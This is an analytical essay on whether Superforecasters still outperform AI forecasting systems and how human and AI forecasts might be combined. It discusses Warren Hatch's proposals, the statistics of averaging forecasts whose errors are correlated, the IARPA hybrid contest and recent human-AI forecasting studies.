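Hatch has invited the leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to compete with the Superforecasters. Both sides would have the same questions, start time, access to information and scoring rules, with "enough questions to matter". In his summer essay he described the response as "crickets". Many of the strongest forecasting bots come from specialist firms such as Cassi and Preseen, so Hatch may be inviting the wrong companies, though he says others are welcome.

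Metaculus already meets much of this demand, with shared questions and one scoring rule, but it doesn't test Superforecasters working as they normally do. Its Pros are a different group, its "team" is a combination of separate forecasts, and its questions resolve within months. The results make it harder to assume that humans still have a large lead on short-term questions, but they don't rule out that Superforecasters working together would beat the bots.

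A decisive contest would need many more questions. In the spring, 99 questions gave a margin of error of plus or minus 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to one point would take about 1,300, more than twice as many as the original Good Judgment Project covered in four years. Distinguishing a gap as small as the summer's 0.26 points from zero would take roughly 19,000, so the organisers should agree beforehand how small a gap counts as a tie.

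They would also have to limit the number of AI entries, since otherwise the machines could win by having more tries. Someone independent should choose and score the questions, because Good Judgment and the AI companies both have a commercial interest in the result. The rules should also define "same information", including whether both sides see market prices and whether the Superforecasters may use AI.

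Good Judgment would like the contest to include regular updates, several time horizons and topics that decision makers have nominated. These conditions would make it a much better test of Hatch's view. But the longer horizons create a difficulty, because an AI system that enters today will be obsolete before a three-year question resolves. The organisers would have to let developers replace their systems along the way, so the result would compare the Superforecasters with a developer's successive systems instead of a single system.

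## How human judgment and AI might be combined

Hatch has favored combining humans and AI since at least 2020, when he said in a Manifold interview that "humans and machines" was the way to go. In September 2025 he told the Guardian that the answer is "human and AI". In February 2026 his company, Good Judgment, called for "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other", a position it says it has argued consistently. Hatch also favors combining Superforecasters with experts rather than choosing between them, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum that "the Boolean is 'and'".

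In the interview, Hatch described three levels at which machines help. At the first, a forecaster uses a computer to help them think, as Hatch does when he fills a spreadsheet with data and looks for base rates. At the second, an algorithm combines a team's forecasts, which he said had improved accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points in the original project. At the third, the combined human forecast goes into a larger system along with big data and machine learning. He also expected the boundary between human and machine work to keep moving, and thought that in some areas, perhaps radiology, people would eventually leave the decisions to machines.

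Good Judgment is building its own AI tools. In his summer 2026 essay, Hatch said they would produce forecasts and generate questions, and promised more news "soon". He gave no product name, release date or accuracy score, so the announcement is not evidence of how well hybrid forecasting works.

### Four designs

"Human and AI" could describe several different arrangements. AI can find news and base rates for a person, who then chooses the probability. A person can correct a finished AI forecast. A program can average human and AI forecasts that were made separately. Or people can write the questions and leave the answers to AI.

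Hatch's remarks most clearly support using AI as a research assistant, which is his first level with a better computer. His third level is close to averaging, although he didn't explain how much weight each source should get. He doesn't recommend in these remarks that people correct finished AI forecasts. Although he emphasises good questions, his remarks don't clearly support having people write them and AI answer them, because he doesn't want to leave geopolitics to the machines and his company is automating part of the question writing.

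Hatch usually describes a different approach, a division of labour in which machines take the data-rich questions and people take the rest, so no single forecast combines the two. This also requires someone to know in advance which side will do better.

### When averaging helps

A less accurate forecaster can improve a more accurate one's forecast if the two make different mistakes. Suppose an AI's typical error is 0.20 and a person's is 0.25. A typical error here is the square root of the Brier score, so the scores are 0.04 and 0.0625. If the human forecast gets weight w and the AI forecast gets 1 − w, the mean squared error of their average is

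0.0625w² + 0.04(1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) × r × 0.25 × 0.20

where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the best human weight is 0.015 ÷ 0.0525, or 29%. The mean squared error is then 0.0357, which is 11% below the AI's own 0.04.

Human input helps only if the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's. In this example the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8.

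| Correlation of errors | Best human weight | Squared error at the best weight, against AI alone | Squared error with equal weights, against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39% lower | 36% lower |
| 0.5 | 29% | 11% lower | 5% lower |
| 0.7 | 15% | 2% lower | 8% higher |
| 0.9 | 0% | no change | 20% higher |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe real forecasters. They assume that neither side consistently forecasts too high or too low, that the organiser knows the errors and the correlation beforehand, and that the human weight can't be negative. The last column shows that giving equal weight to a good AI and a somewhat worse human can easily produce a worse forecast than the AI's alone.

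Human and AI errors are probably highly correlated in practice, because an unexpected event surprises everyone. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human and language-model errors on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that they were positively correlated. Telling the model to concentrate on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder also prove that uncertainty about the AI's quality makes it harder to combine human and AI judgment. If a person knows how the AI's forecasts relate to the outcomes, almost any new information in them is useful. If the person doesn't know, and the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a worse human. This uncertainty is normal because new models appear so often, but scoring their forecasts,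 as Good Judgment does with people's, would reduce it.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a real combination, although they used a market price as the human forecast. Their system, from the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several AI agents that search the news separately, and a supervisor agent then investigates their disagreements. On 1,610 prediction-market questions, the AI had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market 0.111. A mixture with about a third of the weight on the AI scored 0.106, better than either. These figures imply that the AI's and the market's errors had a correlation of roughly 0.8. The weaker AI forecast could still improve on the market price because this correlation was below the limit of 0.94, the square root of 0.111 ÷ 0.126.

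The mixture did not help on ForecastBench's market questions, where the AI was more accurate than the market. The AI alone scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the mixture 0.079. The implied correlation was about the same, but the limit was lower, at 0.88, so mixing could gain almost nothing and slightly wrong weights could easily reduce accuracy. Both results come from 2025 systems. A market price also combines many traders' views, possibly including their own models, so neither result measures what a Superforecaster would add.

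Averaging is therefore most promising when people and AI are about equally accurate, as they roughly are in the ForecastBench and Metaculus results. The limit is then 1, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, a plain average would cut the squared error by 10%. As AI becomes more accurate than people, the limit falls, and people's errors must be less correlated with the AI's for their forecasts to be worth including.

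Superforecasters also face competition from other AI systems. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. That forecaster could be a second AI, which would be much cheaper than a Superforecaster. A Superforecaster is therefore worth including in the average only if they differ from the first AI in more useful ways than another AI would.

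Seeing the AI's answer first would probably make people's forecasts less independent of it. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reanalyses forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and finds that teammates, who saw each other's numbers, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. People who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random, so seeing the numbers may not have caused the overlap. Still, an organisation that wants to average human and AI forecasts should record the human ones before it shows anyone the AI's. This conflicts with using AI as a research assistant if the assistant suggests a probability.

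### The government's hybrid contest

IARPA, which had paid for the original tournament, ran a second one to test combinations of people and machines. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports that the programme ended in May 2020 and beat a human-only baseline by 10%. In his Manifold interview, published the next month, on 11 June (Hsu, 2020, *Warren Hatch on Seeing the Future in the Era of COVID-19*), Hatch said that, as far as he knew, the results of this kind of research had been "inconclusive". The details of the contest mostly support his view.

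*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the entries, a system called SAGE. From April to November 2019, 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, answered questions on SAGE's platform. Some saw only historical data, some also saw a statistical model's forecast, and some could adjust the model. A separate control group of 538 people saw neither data charts nor models. SAGE then combined the human and machine forecasts, giving a model the weight of eight average forecasters on questions with a time series and four on most others.

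Over 398 questions, SAGE's best official method scored 0.3065 and the best control method 0.3398. These scores are on the older Brier scale, and the difference between them is the 10% that IARPA reports. But SAGE's method used the control group's forecasts as well as its own, so it drew on twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues later analyzed the result and found that about 31% of the advantage came from a better formula for combining the control group's forecasts. Adding SAGE's own forecasters raised this to 97%, and including the models in the final average accounted for the remaining 3%.

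That 3% understates what the models contributed, because many of SAGE's forecasters had already seen a model's forecast. On questions where the strongest model was available, groups that could see model forecasts were about 6% more accurate than groups that couldn't, and adding the models' forecasts to the average improved accuracy by another 2% to 3%. None of these gains was statistically significant on its own. Seeing the models' forecasts helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. The models were more useful when few people had answered a question, so their main benefit may have been letting the same number of people cover more questions.

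The researchers found no clear relationship between the features of the questions or data and whether people or the model did better, which fits poorly with Hatch's division of labour. The model and the best human average had different strengths, with a correlation of only 0.3 between their scores across questions, but nobody could say beforehand which would do better on a given question. Near the end, an algorithm predicted this slightly better than chance. The comparison covered only questions with a suitable time series, so it doesn't rule out a human advantage where data are truly sparse.

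*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a retail field experiment that contradicted his division of work between humans and machines more directly. Automated demand forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, while human input helped in stable conditions over longer periods. Shops have plenty of sales data even in uncertain times, so the results may have little bearing on forecasts of wars or elections.

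Good Judgment claims that 100 Superforecasters "defeated" systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people, according to a copy of its track-record page on Longterm Wiki's *The Superforecasters Track Record*. The description fits this contest, but the summary doesn't give scores or the number of questions. If the claim is right, a small group of very good forecasters outperformed a large ordinary crowd with statistical models in 2019. We can't tell from this whether the Superforecasters would have done even better with the models, though SAGE's results for skilled users suggest that they might have.

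This technology is now outdated. SAGE's standard models projected past figures forward and couldn't read the news. Current systems can search for evidence and explain a forecast, which makes them much more useful to human forecasters but also much better able to compete with them.

### People working with language models

The largest experiment on AI as a research assistant for forecasters had encouraging results. In *AI-augmented predictions* (2025), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, including Tetlock, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One assistant was set up to give advice in the style of a superforecaster. Another was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older model that gave no numerical predictions. People using either of the newer assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group.

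The success of the poor assistant makes the result harder to interpret. Perhaps people ignored its bad numbers and used its facts, or perhaps discussing the question with any capable model made them think more carefully. If so, the quality of the AI's own forecast matters less than one might expect. But one of the six questions produced extreme results, and without it the good assistant's gain was 41% and the poor one's was 29%. Because removing one question changes the result this much, the conclusion needs to be tested on many more questions. The experiment also shows only that AI helped people, not whether people would have improved on the AI, which matters more now that AI forecasts well on its own.

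Human forecasts can also improve AI forecasts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 study, also led by Schoenegger, in which language models became 17% to 28% more accurate after receiving the median human forecast. The models of that time were weaker than today's, so human forecasts could help them more.

Outside forecasting tournaments, a person with AI usually beats a person alone but not the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 review of 106 experiments, in which the combination beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one case cited in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people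 were bad at judging when to trust the AI, so the pair was right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone and 55% for the person alone.

These experiments covered many kinds of task and older AI systems, but the pattern is a reason for caution about having people correct AI forecasts. As the AI improves, a correction becomes more likely to make the forecast worse.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a similar result from a small pilot. Participants, recruited by flyer in Berkeley, forecast 30 live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked in teams of three but entered their own forecasts. Some teams had one of four AI models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming later sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

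| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, slightly better than people without AI and far worse than the AI alone. Those who used the AI to check a guess scored worse than 25, the score for always forecasting 50%. Ming thinks they used the model to confirm what they already believed.

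Hatch could point to the nine people who scored 3.8. According to Ming's notes, they explored what might upset the expected course of events while the model handled the parts with good data. This is almost exactly Hatch's division of labour within a single question. The nine also scored much higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, traits that Good Judgment would want in a Superforecaster.

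But nine people is a very small group, and Ming sorted them after the fact, so she can't show that their way of working caused their accuracy. Someone who had looked up the Polymarket price would also have scored about 3.5, and she doesn't mention a rule against it. She calls the results preliminary and is preparing a larger study. A useful test of Hatch's view would randomly assign Superforecasters to work with or without a current AI system, and also score that system alone on the same questions.

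### What would be left for human forecasters

Tetlock's view of the future seems to have changed. Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock once called geopolitics "an algorithm-unfriendly domain" and doubted that people would give up control of it. At the Harvard panel in June 2026, Tetlock called it "strange" to spend so much time improving human probability judgment when AI might soon catch up.

Ezra Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued on the same panel that the field should focus on being useful. According to Harvard Kennedy School, he wants researchers to start from the questions policymakers care about rather than from the academic literature. This supports Hatch's case for question writing, but that work may not employ many forecasters, because a few people who understand a client's problem could write questions for a machine that answers thousands of them.

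Some people will also build and supervise the machines. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who make forecasting bots, suggests that humans could have a significant role in sensemaking, or working out what the available information means. But forecasting expertise doesn't transfer easily to bots. Builders who copied elaborate techniques from human forecasters often got no benefit from them in the tournament.

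People could also explain forecasts to clients. Good Judgment already sells its probabilities with the forecasters' comments, and a client can ask a forecaster what would change their mind. AI can also produce explanations on demand. Harford warns that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, so a good explanation can't replace a record of accuracy.

Harford sees more value in the work of forecasting itself. He compares asking AI for a forecast to having it write an essay, which skips the thinking a person would do while drafting. Scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision makers consider the future together. He also cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. This is a good reason for organisations to make their own forecasts even if a machine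 is more accurate, and it could help the part of Good Judgment's business that trains clients' staff. It is a weaker reason to buy forecasts from Superforecasters, because the client would miss the exercise, as it would with AI.

The third speaker at Harvard, the former homeland security official Juliette Kayyem, wants prediction to take her "up to the point of decision", with a human responsible for what happens next. Harford worries about who controls the predictions, because forecasts can shape events as well as describe them, and some of the world's most powerful companies would own the systems that make them.

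Kayyem's principle protects decision makers, who are usually not the forecasters. Hatch said on Manifold that a forecaster who gives a 2% chance of a pandemic can wait and see what happens, but a decision maker may find 2% far too high and have to act. An official could accept full responsibility for that decision whether the 2% came from a Superforecaster or a machine.
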